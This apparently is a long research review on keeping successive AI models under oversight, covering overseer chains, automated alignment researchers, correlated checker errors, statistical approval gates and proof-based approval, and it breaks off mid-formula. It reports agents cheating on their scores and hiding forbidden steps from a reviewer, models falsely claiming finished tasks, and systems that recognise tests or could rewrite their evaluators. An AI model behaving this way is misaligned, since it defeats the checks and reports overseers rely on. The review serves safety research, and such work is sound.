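A favourable slope alone does not give a chain a good chance of success. A chain that starts from parity has a 50% chance of failing at the first step. Only about 10% of such chains survive the first five steps, and more than half of those fail later. A 400-point starting lead avoids most of the early danger, so people's ability to check the first few models thoroughly could matter more than anything they do later. Three of the four games have a favourable slope, but two of those three have low success rates at a 400-point gap because their overseers begin too far behind.

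The third row shows the effect of a skill plateau. After ten steps, this chain has done as well as one whose lead grows forever. But its lead has stopped at 800 points, where each step fails about 1% of the time, so an endless chain will eventually fail. A higher plateau only delays failure, with a half-life of about 690 steps at 1,200 points. If the overseer's skill levels off while the overseen model's keeps rising, the lead shrinks and the chain fails sooner. Engels and colleagues' account of skill includes a plateau for both players, so under it no endless chain survives unless the overseer's chance of winning each step eventually reaches 100%. Their estimates for the four games assume that models have not reached a plateau.

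The calculation also assumes that capability rises in equal steps. Hubinger expects the gap between successive models to widen, because he thinks capabilities grow exponentially. If each gain were twice the one before, the latest gain would be about as large as all earlier gains together, and the overseer would always lack the latest gain of the model it was testing. The overseer's skill would then have to rise more than twice as steeply with capability as the tested model's. Whether the gap widens depends on how capability is measured. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but scores that combine many benchmarks have risen by a fairly steady number of points a year. The Elo formula depends on differences in Elo points, so exponential growth in task length does not by itself show that oversight is getting harder.

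The product is calculated as if every failed step were final. In practice, people might later find a flaw in a model they had approved, then correct or withdraw the model. That failure would add to the cumulative total without ending the chain. People could no longer correct the failure if the model had already passed its flaw to successors and they no longer had a checker they could trust.

### Automated alignment researchers

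The inductive plan also requires models that can do alignment research, and several recent experiments suggest that they can do some of it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that frontier models now help develop their successors. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, a task close to the inductive step. The agents outperformed human researchers.

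In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to train one of ten failures out of a model: sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, obedience to instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, then shared the score and tried again.

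The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If training raises a model's honesty from 60% of cases to 90%, the method has achieved three quarters of the possible improvement. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once, and Chen and colleagues combined the results so that a method scored zero overall unless it improved every one. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

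The agents improved the model on all ten failures. For each failure, their top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose to test further still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced misbehaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations with an auditing program. If a method works on larger models, developers can apply it to a successor before the successor fails.

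For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took about six hours on average to overtake it. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

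Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The people had one attempt and could not revise an idea after seeing it fail. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so part of it is luck. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the people received $150.

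Most of the experiment also reverses the order of the chain, because Opus 4.8 is far more capable than its main targets, which had between two and seven billion parameters. In a separate test closer to the proposal, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples, and the trained model's alignment scores approached those of the released model. But those scores cover only the same ten failures.

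All ten were well known, and each had several public benchmarks. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. People would therefore have to recognise a new kind of failure and build several good tests for it before agents could start. Automation may reduce routine corrections to very little work without helping much with the unfamiliar failures that require a fresh start.

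Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and excluded those runs. The agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The reviewer caught some of this cheating, but it was also Opus 4.8 and shared the agents' weaknesses, so nobody knows how much it missed.

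### Errors that related models share

A checker is most useful when it notices mistakes the checked model misses. But successive models often learn from much of the same text, go through similar training and sometimes learn from each other's output. If their shared training data treat an insecure way of storing passwords as safe, one model will write the insecure code and the other will approve it, even if neither is scheming.

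Bowkis and colleagues argue that shared errors could make the whole chain fail without warning. They distinguish errors in individual pieces of research from errors in combining them. Suppose 50 experiments, all designed by copies of one model, indicate that its successor is honest. They would be strong evidence if they were independent, but they are worth little more than one experiment if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption about how dishonesty would look. The safety assessment can then be badly wrong even though each experiment was correct within its own scope. Running more of these experiments reduces chance error, the kind that statistical approval rules control, but doesn't correct the shared assumption.

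They also expect mistakes in automated research to be harder to find than human ones. Training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Models may also make mistakes that no one would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Current models already give some cause for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples.

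Scientists also make shared errors. Most 19th-century physicists believed in an invisible medium that carried light, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this kind of correction depends on being able to fail safely. If the first clear sign of a wrong assessment is how a powerful misaligned model behaves after its release, correction may come too late.

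Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the protection from combining safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. In a simple example, there are ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, and any one of them is enough to prevent disaster. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the chance of disaster is 10%, the same as with one safeguard. A small overlap still greatly increases the risk. If a shared flaw defeats all ten in 1% of cases, the chance of disaster is about 1%, even if the safeguards otherwise fail independently.

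The same overlap undermines the slope condition. In the chain whose overseer starts 400 points ahead and gains 50 at each step, each new model might also have a 1% chance of a flaw that its overseer, however skilled, cannot see because the two think in the same way. The chance of success after 100 steps would then fall from 68% to 25%, and over an endless chain it would fall to zero. If the 1% applies only once, to a single blind spot that every model would inherit, the endless chain still has about a 67% chance of success. Shared errors therefore make eventual failure certain only if new ones keep appearing at a rate that does not fall fast enough.

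Developers can try to reduce the overlap by choosing a checker from another company's model family. Kim and Choi's experiments give some support for this, since they detected no hidden transfer of preferences between a judge and a student from different families. But models from different companies still learn from much of the same text. People can also keep reviewing the most important results themselves and instruct the models to avoid any recurring errors they notice. Hubinger puts more hope in examining a model's internal workings. A more capable model may be better at acting aligned in a test, but it isn't clearly better at doing so without thinking about the test.

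Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour a safeguard that fails in different circumstances from the others over a more reliable one that fails when they do. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways such techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes. Their analysis is theoretical, so it does not show how often a real model and its successor miss the same faults. Developers could measure this by planting faults in a model and comparing which ones different checkers find, but only for the faults they think to plant.

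Correction budgets count only observed failures. If successive models increasingly missed the same kinds of faults, the budgets could fall towards zero while the number of undetected faults stayed the same.

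## Approving new models under a fixed total error allowance

An AI checker may miss faults it shares with the model it checks, so developers can also test the old and new models on the same fresh tasks and replace the old one only if the new one does clearly better. An *approval gate* is a rule that decides whether a proposed model or update may replace the current one. Results on any finite set of tasks can be misleading, so a gate will sometimes approve an update that it should have rejected. If each bad update has a constant 1% chance of being approved, and bad updates keep coming, the wrong approvals never stop. The gate therefore has to become stricter over time, but if it becomes too strict, it will also reject improvements.

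### Gradual deterioration in medical software

Medical regulators have had to consider this problem because software is much easier to change than a drug. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting makers of software that learns from data deploy updates without a separate review if they followed a procedure the agency had approved in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) treats such a procedure as a long series of statistical tests.

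In the simulations, the software detects a disease. Its *sensitivity* is the share of ill patients it identifies, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update is acceptable if it is better on one measure and at most five percentage points worse on the other. This margin allows useful trade-offs, but it also allows *bio-creep*, a term from drug testing for the gradual decline that can occur when each new treatment only has to be about as good as the last. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update is acceptable compared with the model before it, but together they leave the software 1.25 points worse on both measures.

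Feng and colleagues simulated a long sequence of such updates 50 times. A policy they call Reset, which compares each update only with the current model, approved an average of about nine updates per sequence. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, and specificity fell by almost as much. Under a policy called Baseline, which compares each update with the original model, performance ended within a percentage point of where it started.

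Baseline did badly in another simulation, in which the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and recovered. After those 15 rounds, an update could be much worse than the current model and still beat the original, so Baseline kept approving bad updates. Its final sensitivity was 74.9%, compared with 80.1% for Reset.

Feng and colleagues therefore define a *bad approval* as the approval of an update that is unacceptable compared with any previously approved model. They limit the *bad approval count*, the expected number of bad approvals in a given period. Their policy compares each update with the approved models in order, from the oldest to the newest, and stops at the first comparison the update fails. Because the order is fixed, a single error probability covers all the comparisons for one update. The policy keeps the sum of these probabilities over the last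 15 rounds at or below 0.2. In the two simulations, it finished with sensitivities of 77.8% and 79.9%, so it avoided the worst result both times.

### Dividing one allowance over endless decisions

Because the policy counts only the last 15 rounds, it gets back its allowance for older tests. Over 1,500 rounds, its guarantee permits about 20 bad approvals, and over an endless run it permits infinitely many. To limit the chance of *ever* making a bad approval, a gate has to divide one total allowance, δ, among all the decisions it will ever make. One way is to let decision k have a probability of at most

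α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

of approving the update if the update is bad. With δ = 0.05, the first decision gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045.

These shares never add up to more than δ. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the sum of the first K shares is

δ × [(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + … + (1/K − 1/(K + 1))].

Everything cancels except the first and last terms, which leaves δ × [1 − 1/(K + 1)].

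The rest of the proof uses the inequality behind the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, known as the *union bound*. It gives

P(at least one bad approval) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = δ.

So the gate has at least a 95% chance of never approving a bad update, even if it runs forever. The proof does not assume that the decisions are independent, so developers can base each proposal on the results of earlier ones. But given everything that happened before it, each test must have at most an α_k chance of approving a bad update. A gate that tests every update at a fixed 5% lacks this guarantee, and if its errors are independent, it could have an 87% chance of approving at least one of 40 bad updates.

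The drawback is that later updates need stronger evidence. Feng and colleagues note that a policy that counts all past tests uses up its allowance and never regains any, so it gradually loses the power to approve anything. Statisticians call this *alpha-death*, after the usual symbol for an error rate. Even the 15-round policy was slow. When each proposal improved both measures by about four points over the current model, the sensitivity of its approved model averaged 75.3% over 20 rounds, compared with 77.1% for Reset and 79.0% for a policy that approved everything.

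Feng and colleagues also tried returning part of the allowance whenever a model proved clearly better than an earlier benchmark. This helped little when models improved slowly, because the policy rarely found a new benchmark. They conclude that their automatic policies cannot control errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of good updates. They suggest human experts might analyse the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

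### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, a paper they revised in 2026, apply a lifetime allowance to AI systems that modify themselves. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. Their protocol has five steps:

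1. The system or its developers propose changes and may screen them on development data.
2. They choose one candidate and freeze it, along with the current model, the score and the test.
3. They reserve α_k for the decision before they see any results.
4. They compare the two models on freshly sampled tasks, and adopt the candidate only if it passes the test.
5. They record the attempt and the allowance it used, whether or not the candidate passed.

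Here k counts every attempt at approval, including those that fail. A failed attempt permanently uses up its share of the allowance, and restarting the program must not reset k. Otherwise, developers could resubmit a worthless change until it passed by luck, much as some of Chen and colleagues' automated researchers resubmitted unchanged methods in the hope of a better score.

One of the tests is a series of bets that the candidate will beat the current model on the next task. An imaginary stake starts at 1, and each bet risks a fixed fraction of the current stake. If that fraction is one fifth, a win multiplies the stake by 1.2, a loss multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better than the current model, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 1/α_k is at most α_k. Developers can therefore check the stake as often as they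 like and approve the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 1/α_k. The first decision requires a stake of 40, the tenth 2,200 and the 1,000th about 20 million. A candidate that won every time would need 21, 43 and 93 wins respectively.

If each test is valid, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every change the gate approves strictly improves the chosen score. When this holds, bio-creep cannot occur on that score, because a model that beats its predecessor also beats every model the predecessor beat. Wu and colleagues point out that bio-creep could occur if the gate tolerated small losses.

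The guarantee limits bad approvals but not corrections. A new model can score higher than the old one and still fail in ten ways that its developers have to correct. If this happens in every generation, the cumulative number of corrections grows without limit, even if the gate never approves a bad update. The gate reduces corrections only by blocking updates that would have needed more of them.

### How the gate performed

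Wu and colleagues first tested the gate on a problem small enough to calculate the true effect of every change. A program estimates the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into between 8 and 64 intervals. Its score is the share of the 36 areas it estimates to within some tolerance. Each of 2,000 simulated runs started with 16 intervals and lasted 40 rounds. In each round, a random change to the number of intervals was proposed. All policies except the one that rejects everything first screened the change on eight sampled tasks.

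| Tolerance | Policy | Runs with a bad approval | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Approve after screening | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Test each change at 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Share a total allowance of 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Approve after screening | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Test each change at 5% | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
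| 0.0001 | Share a total allowance of 5% | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0% | 33.3% | 0 |

Wu and colleagues also ran an existing statistical method for dividing an allowance, and it gave exactly the same results as their own. At the looser tolerance, the shared allowance prevented the errors that screening alone let through, but it required about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change at 5% also prevented those errors, with fewer comparisons. At the stricter tolerance, screening alone let no errors through. The experiment shows that testing can be worth the extra comparisons, but it gives no reason to prefer a shared allowance to separate tests. Zero errors in 2,000 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.19%.

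In a second set of simulations, with noisier observations, the shared allowance did reduce errors. Between 0.15% and 0.20% of runs contained a bad approval, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when the gate tested each change at 5%. Nearly all the prevented errors were approvals of changes that made no difference, which count as bad because they are not improvements. The gate also missed more improvements under the shared allowance. Where gains were smallest, it approved about one improvement in every three runs, compared with four in every three runs when it tested each change separately.

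This is partly because Wu and colleagues allowed at most 512 observations per decision. A new model with a true gain of 0.10 had a 24% chance of passing the test at the first decision, 5% at the tenth and 1% at the 40th. No test with the same number of observations could raise that chance above 15% at the tenth decision or 4% at the 40th.

Wu and colleagues also used the gate while training an image classifier. For each of two decisions, they drew 25,000 images at random from a fixed pool. In the first, only the candidate was right 3,941 times and only the current model was right 954 times, so the gate approved the candidate. They trained the next candidate from the approved one. It had looked slightly better on the development data, but this time the counts were 401 and 405, and the gate rejected it. The trial shows that developers can use the protocol in practice, but two decisions are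 far too few to measure a lifetime error rate.

Two later papers apply similar gates to agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools while the underlying language model stays the same. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) considers agents that help produce the data and the evaluator that the gate uses to judge them. Most of the theorems behind such gates assume that both come from outside, so Sengupta describes it as an open conjecture that the guarantees still hold. The main software-engineering trials left out the part of the system that builds on Wu and colleagues' gate because it was too slow, so they do not show how well that part works. The rest of the system solved four or five more of 52 problems with two strong models.

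*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for approving updates that is meant to stop an agent from getting worse at tasks it could already do. The gate requires a large enough gain on tasks the agent used to fail and a small enough average change on the others. If the error probabilities of all the decisions total at most 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the gains the gate guarantees for each approved update accumulate.

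This caution caps performance. Suppose an agent fails 4% of its tasks, and the gate permits an average change of three points on the rest. The gate counts that whole change as a possible loss of 2.9 points over all tasks. If measurement error could add another two points, an update must gain at least 4.9 points on the failed tasks to be approved. But fixing every failure would gain only four points, so the gate could not approve even that update. Cai and colleagues avoid this cap with a rule that measures each candidate's actual losses on the old tasks.

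### Limited risk and unlimited improvement

A gate that rejects every update never approves an unsafe one, but it also prevents improvement. Scrivens therefore requires that the probabilities of accepting an unsafe update have a finite sum and that the probabilities of accepting a safe one have an infinite sum, so that improvement never ends. According to the paper, a single-author preprint, no gate that works by classifying updates can satisfy both conditions if its risk falls as a power of the number of decisions.

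Such a gate looks at some features of each update, such as how much it changes the model's parameters, and accepts the update if the features look safe. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap, so that any features a safe update might have could also belong to an unsafe one. Let α_k be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe update at decision k, and t_k the probability that it accepts a safe one. Then

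t_k ≤ C × α_k^β,

where C and β depend on the amount of overlap, and β is between zero and one.

To see why, let L be the number of times more common a given set of features is among safe updates than among unsafe ones. We can calculate t_k by weighting each unsafe update that the gate accepts by its L. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, bounds this weighted average by the product of C, which depends only on L, and α_k^β, which depends only on how many unsafe updates the gate accepts. So a gate can accept very few unsafe updates only by limiting itself to features that are rare among them, and few safe updates have those features either.

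Suppose the features reduce to a single score, which follows one bell curve for safe updates and another for unsafe ones. The *separation* is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At a separation of 1, the inequality holds with β = 2/3 and C of about 2.7, so dividing α_k by 1,000 divides the limit on t_k by 100. If the gate uses the shares 0.05/[k(k + 1)], the limits on t_k fall roughly as 1/k^(4/3), so their sum is finite. The gate would then accept at most about 1.1 safe updates on average over an endless run.

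The argument works whenever α_k falls at least as fast as 1/k^p for some p above 1, provided the overlap is of a suitable kind, as it is for bell curves. The closer p is to 1, the closer β has to be to 1. The inequality still holds for such β, but with a larger C.

Scrivens acknowledges an exception for risks that fall more slowly. If α_k is proportional to 1/(k·ln²k), the risks still have a finite sum, but the inequality no longer implies that the t_k do too. When the distributions are bell curves, the best possible classifier then accepts an unlimited number of safe updates on average. So a classifier can, in principle, allow unlimited improvement while keeping total risk finite.

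Scrivens also calculates the most any classifier can achieve in a limited number of decisions, and by that calculation the exception gains little in practice. The best plan is to divide the total risk equally among the decisions. The table gives the results for a separation of 1 and a total risk of 1, assuming every proposal is a genuine improvement.

| Decisions | Most improvements accepted, on average |
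|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 |
| 100,000 | 54.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 |

The gate therefore accepts only about 87 of a million improvements. A total risk of 1 is also a very loose limit, since it would permit one unsafe approval on average if every proposal were unsafe. With a total of 0.05, the formula gives about eight accepted improvements. Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 in three physical control systems, which would lower the ceiling further. Scrivens instead recommends gates that accept an update only after proving it safe, which the inequality does not restrict.

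### Gathering more evidence

This result is compatible with Wu and colleagues' because the two systems use different evidence. Wu and colleagues' gate can test later candidates on more tasks, so it can have an 80% chance of approving a given improvement at every decision while its total risk stays finite. Scrivens's classifier receives the same kind of features at the millionth decision as at the first. Its approval threshold can be raised, but it cannot test an update more thoroughly.

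Their paper includes a result much like Scrivens's for gates that cannot do this. Suppose no set of results is more than C times as likely for the actual candidate as for one that makes no difference. If the gate would approve a candidate that makes no difference with probability at most α_k, it approves the actual candidate with probability at most C × α_k. The expected number of approvals over an endless run is then at most C × δ, so approvals eventually stop. There is no exception here for slowly falling risks, because the limit on each approval's probability is proportional to α_k. With 512 win-or-lose observations per decision, C can be as large as 2^512, so the result does not help predict when the last approval will come.

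If approvals do stop, and developers release only approved models, there are no new generations. The cumulative total of corrections is then finite, but only because developers are no longer replacing their models.

Combining n measurements with independent errors multiplies the separation in Scrivens's example by √n. With 32 measurements of each update instead of one, a gate with a one-in-a-million chance of accepting an unsafe update would accept about 80% of the safe ones. It would therefore accept about 800,000 of the million improvements, compared with 87 using a single measurement. But each measurement has to add new information. If an update looks safe because of a feature that has little to do with its behaviour, measuring that feature 32 times is no better than measuring it once.

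For gates like Wu and colleagues', one can calculate how much evidence is enough. If scores lie between zero and one and the true gain is g, a simple fixed-sample test has at least an 80% chance of approving the candidate when the number of paired comparisons exceeds

(2/g²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/0.2))².

The table applies this formula to a true gain of 0.05 and a total allowance of 0.05.

| Decision | Permitted chance of a bad approval | Comparisons sufficient for 80% power |
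|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 40 | 8,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,200 | 13,100 |
| 100 | 1 in 202,000 | 18,200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 20 million | 23,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 trillion | 37,000 |

By the 1,000th decision, the permitted error is 500,000 times smaller than at the first, but the gate needs less than three times as many comparisons, because the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of k. These comparison counts are sufficient for this test, and a better test might need fewer. A developer who makes two decisions a year will probably never get past the tenth or twentieth, and up to that point the lifetime guarantee adds little to the amount of testing required.

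The size of the gain matters much more, because halving it quadruples the number of comparisons needed. If each proposal improved the score by half as much as the one before, starting from 0.05, the tenth would need about 3.4 billion comparisons. Gains have to shrink eventually on a fixed score that cannot exceed one, since there is room for at most 20 improvements of 0.05. The gains from an endless series of approvals must have a finite sum, so on the whole they must fall faster than 1/j, where j counts approvals. The number of comparisons therefore eventually has to grow roughly as j² or faster. An endless series of approvals on one score is possible in theory, but it would need more and more comparisons for smaller and smaller gains.

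### Rare failures and changing measures

A gate that tests for a higher average score may approve a model that is more likely to cause a disaster. Suppose a candidate raises the average score by 0.05 but deletes a customer's database once in every million tasks. The chance of seeing even one deletion in 23,100 tests is only about 2%, and one deletion would hardly change the average. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses.

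To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, developers need about three million trials without a failure, because a model with exactly that rate would have a 5% chance of passing them all. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total. Using the 1,000th decision's share of the allowance instead of 5% would raise the number of trials required without a failure to about 17 million.

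The number of trials needed to confirm that a hazard is low enough grows in inverse proportion to the hazard allowed. Take the earlier example of a hazard that falls as 0.01/k² in generation k, which leaves a good chance of surviving an endless sequence. Suppose, very generously, that one trial could reproduce everything that might happen while a generation is in use. Confirming with 95% confidence that the hazard is that low would take about 30,000 trials without a disaster for the tenth generation and three million for the 100th. Developers can therefore make the risk of a statistical mistake fall quickly with a modest amount of extra testing, but they cannot show by testing alone that the risk of disaster falls as quickly.

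The guarantee also depends on the tests continuing to measure the right thing. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the relative performance of models changed over time. Each proposed model was worse on average than the current one but better at certain times, and their policy sometimes approved one after a period when it had performed well. Sensitivity averaged 68.7%, compared with 71.2% if the original model had stayed in place. Cai and colleagues subtract the accumulated change in users' tasks from the guaranteed gains, so no guaranteed gain is left if the tasks change faster than the agent improves.

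Wu and colleagues require the evaluator, the test data and the record of spent allowance to be beyond the reach of the system under test. Otherwise, an agent could raise its score by rewriting the scoring program. Even then, a system that gets repeated feedback from one pool of test items may improve on those items without improving on others. A model that recognises the tests may also behave better on them than in use. Its higher score would then not be due to chance, so a stricter α_k would not help.

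Developers also tend to replace their tests as models improve, because old tests become too easy or no longer cover what a new model can do. Each new score needs its own argument for validity, and if developers start a fresh 5% allowance each time, they lose the lifetime guarantee. After 20 such changes, the union bound on the chance of a bad approval is 100%. To keep the guarantee, they would also have to divide the allowance among the scores, for example by giving the jth score a total of δ/[j(j + 1)] for all the decisions that use it.

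## Proving that a successor is safe

Requiring proof can remove the chance of approving a bad update, which always remains when a gate relies on test results. Suppose a gate approves a model only after checking a proof that the model has some stated property, such as never letting a robot it controls exceed walking pace. If the proof system is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements, the gate cannot approve a model without that property. The chance of a wrong approval is then zero at each decision and zero in total over an endless sequence. The gate never has to become stricter, and the correction budgets no longer need to cover failures that would violate the property.

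Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A short program can confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, however ingenious the proof is. Unlike an overseer judging a debate, the program doesn't have to keep up with the model's abilities. Developers can therefore let a capable model that they don't trust look for the proofs.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with a problem-solving routine, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, any known facts about the environment, and a *utility function* that assigns a value to the machine's future, such as its expected total reward. The program rewrites itself only after proving that switching to the new version now has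 higher utility than continuing unchanged.

A machine that carries on without switching keeps searching for other rewrites. If waiting for a better rewrite were worth more than switching now, the machine could not prove that it should switch. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, given the utility function and consistent axioms. The machine does not have to calculate the exact utility of switching or of carrying on. It may be easy to prove, for instance, that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment the change takes.

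But a Gödel machine ignores every improvement it cannot prove. Some improvements cannot be proved from its axioms, since any consistent system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Others have proofs that need more time or memory than the machine has. A Gödel machine could therefore be perfectly safe and never change. Later systems that borrow the name do not require proof. Wu and colleagues' version uses statistical tests, and Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps changes according to how well they work on programming tasks.

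Schmidhuber also claims that a proof in favour of one rewrite covers all the later rewrites it affects. This follows from the definition of utility, which includes the machine's whole future. But it makes the proof harder to find, because if the new version will go on rewriting itself, the machine has to prove something about changes it cannot yet predict.

### Why an agent cannot trust all its own proofs

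Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which then do the same. They call this *tiling* because it creates a repeating pattern.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) set out the difficulty using a simple design. An agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component may suggest another action, along with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. If the agent verifies the proof, it takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the default.

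Now suppose the suggestion is to build a successor of the same design. The agent cannot list everything the successor will do, especially if the successor is more capable. It knows only that the successor will act on valid proofs. To conclude that the successor's actions will be good, it needs the general principle that whatever the successor's system proves is true. Human designers use this principle when they decide that the original agent is safe. The agent needs to prove it inside its own system, which Löb's theorem rules out if the successor uses the same system.

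The theorem concerns statements of the form "if this system proves P, then P is true". A system T can prove such a statement only if it can already prove P. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Add "P is false" to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove P.
2. If T does not prove P, adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. So the enlarged system has proved its own consistency.
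3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.
4. So "P is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

An agent whose system contained the general principle about itself could therefore prove anything, including that every possible action is at least as good as the default, so it would approve disastrous actions as readily as good ones. Without the principle, it cannot use this argument to approve even an obviously safe successor. This dilemma is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

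Fallenstein and Soares also illustrate the effects of excessive trust with an example that does not rely on the details of formal logic. An agent wants someone to press a button but does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. The agent concludes that the button will be pressed in both cases, so it waits. Every later version reasons in the same way, and the button is never pressed. They call this the *procrastination paradox*. An agent required to run a safety test "at some point" could postpone it indefinitely by the same reasoning.

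### A chain of three agents

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker formal system than its predecessor's. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the principle that whatever T₁ proves is true.

| Agent | System it uses | Successor's system | Can it approve the successor? |
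|---|---|---|---|
| A | T₂ | T₁ | Yes |
| B | T₁ | T₀ | Yes |
| C | T₀ | T₀ | Not by this argument |

Agent A knows that B will act only on proofs in T₁. A's system includes the principle that such proofs are correct, so A can prove that B's actions will be good. B can reason the same way about C. But C's system has no such principle for proofs in T₀. C can show that its successor would act only on those proofs, but not that the resulting actions would be good, so the chain ends after two replacements.

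Starting at a higher level allows more replacements. An agent that starts with T₇ allows seven, and one that starts with T₁₀₀ allows 100, enough for 50 years at two releases a year. A single further assumption, which set theorists often make, is enough to show that every level is consistent. The loss of strength therefore need not matter much for a limited number of generations, although somebody has to choose that number in advance.

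### Ways round the obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares consider another approach more promising. It uses an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which trusts certain proofs made in the *next* one, so the chain never has to end. This trust covers only statements that a condition holds at every time t, where a computer could check the condition for any given t. "Up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world" is such a condition if the environment is computable. "The button gets pressed eventually" does not qualify, because it says only that the button is pressed at some time. The approach is therefore better suited to ruling out events than to guaranteeing that a goal is eventually reached.

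An agent can also rely on probabilities instead of proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility preserve their properties over time. However, if each agent is only 99.9% sure that its successor is safe, wrong approvals can accumulate again, so the doubts have to shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Probabilistic systems can also face paradoxes. Fallenstein and Soares report that one such system, by Christiano and others, suffered from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as systems based on proof.

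A version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and speed, so limiting an agent's computing power does not solve the problem by itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) presents another paper by Fallenstein and Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about its future versions.

Developers can avoid the obstacle by proving the property of each new model themselves. They can prove in ZFC that a particular controller keeps a robot below walking pace without assuming that everything ZFC proves is true, and they can use ZFC again for the next controller. The obstacle arises when an agent has to approve a successor on the grounds that the successor will itself rely on proofs. Direct proof doesn't use those grounds, so the developers must prove something about each new model's behaviour.

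### A proof for small updates

Scrivens proposes a gate that proves something much more modest, namely that a small change to a model's parameters cannot change its behaviour enough to matter. One example is a controller that steers a simulated robot between obstacles. Over a fixed list of journeys, the robot's closest approach to an obstacle is the *margin*, m. A *Lipschitz constant*, L, is an upper limit on how far the robot's path can shift for each unit of change in the controller's parameters. If a new controller lies within a distance

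r = m/L

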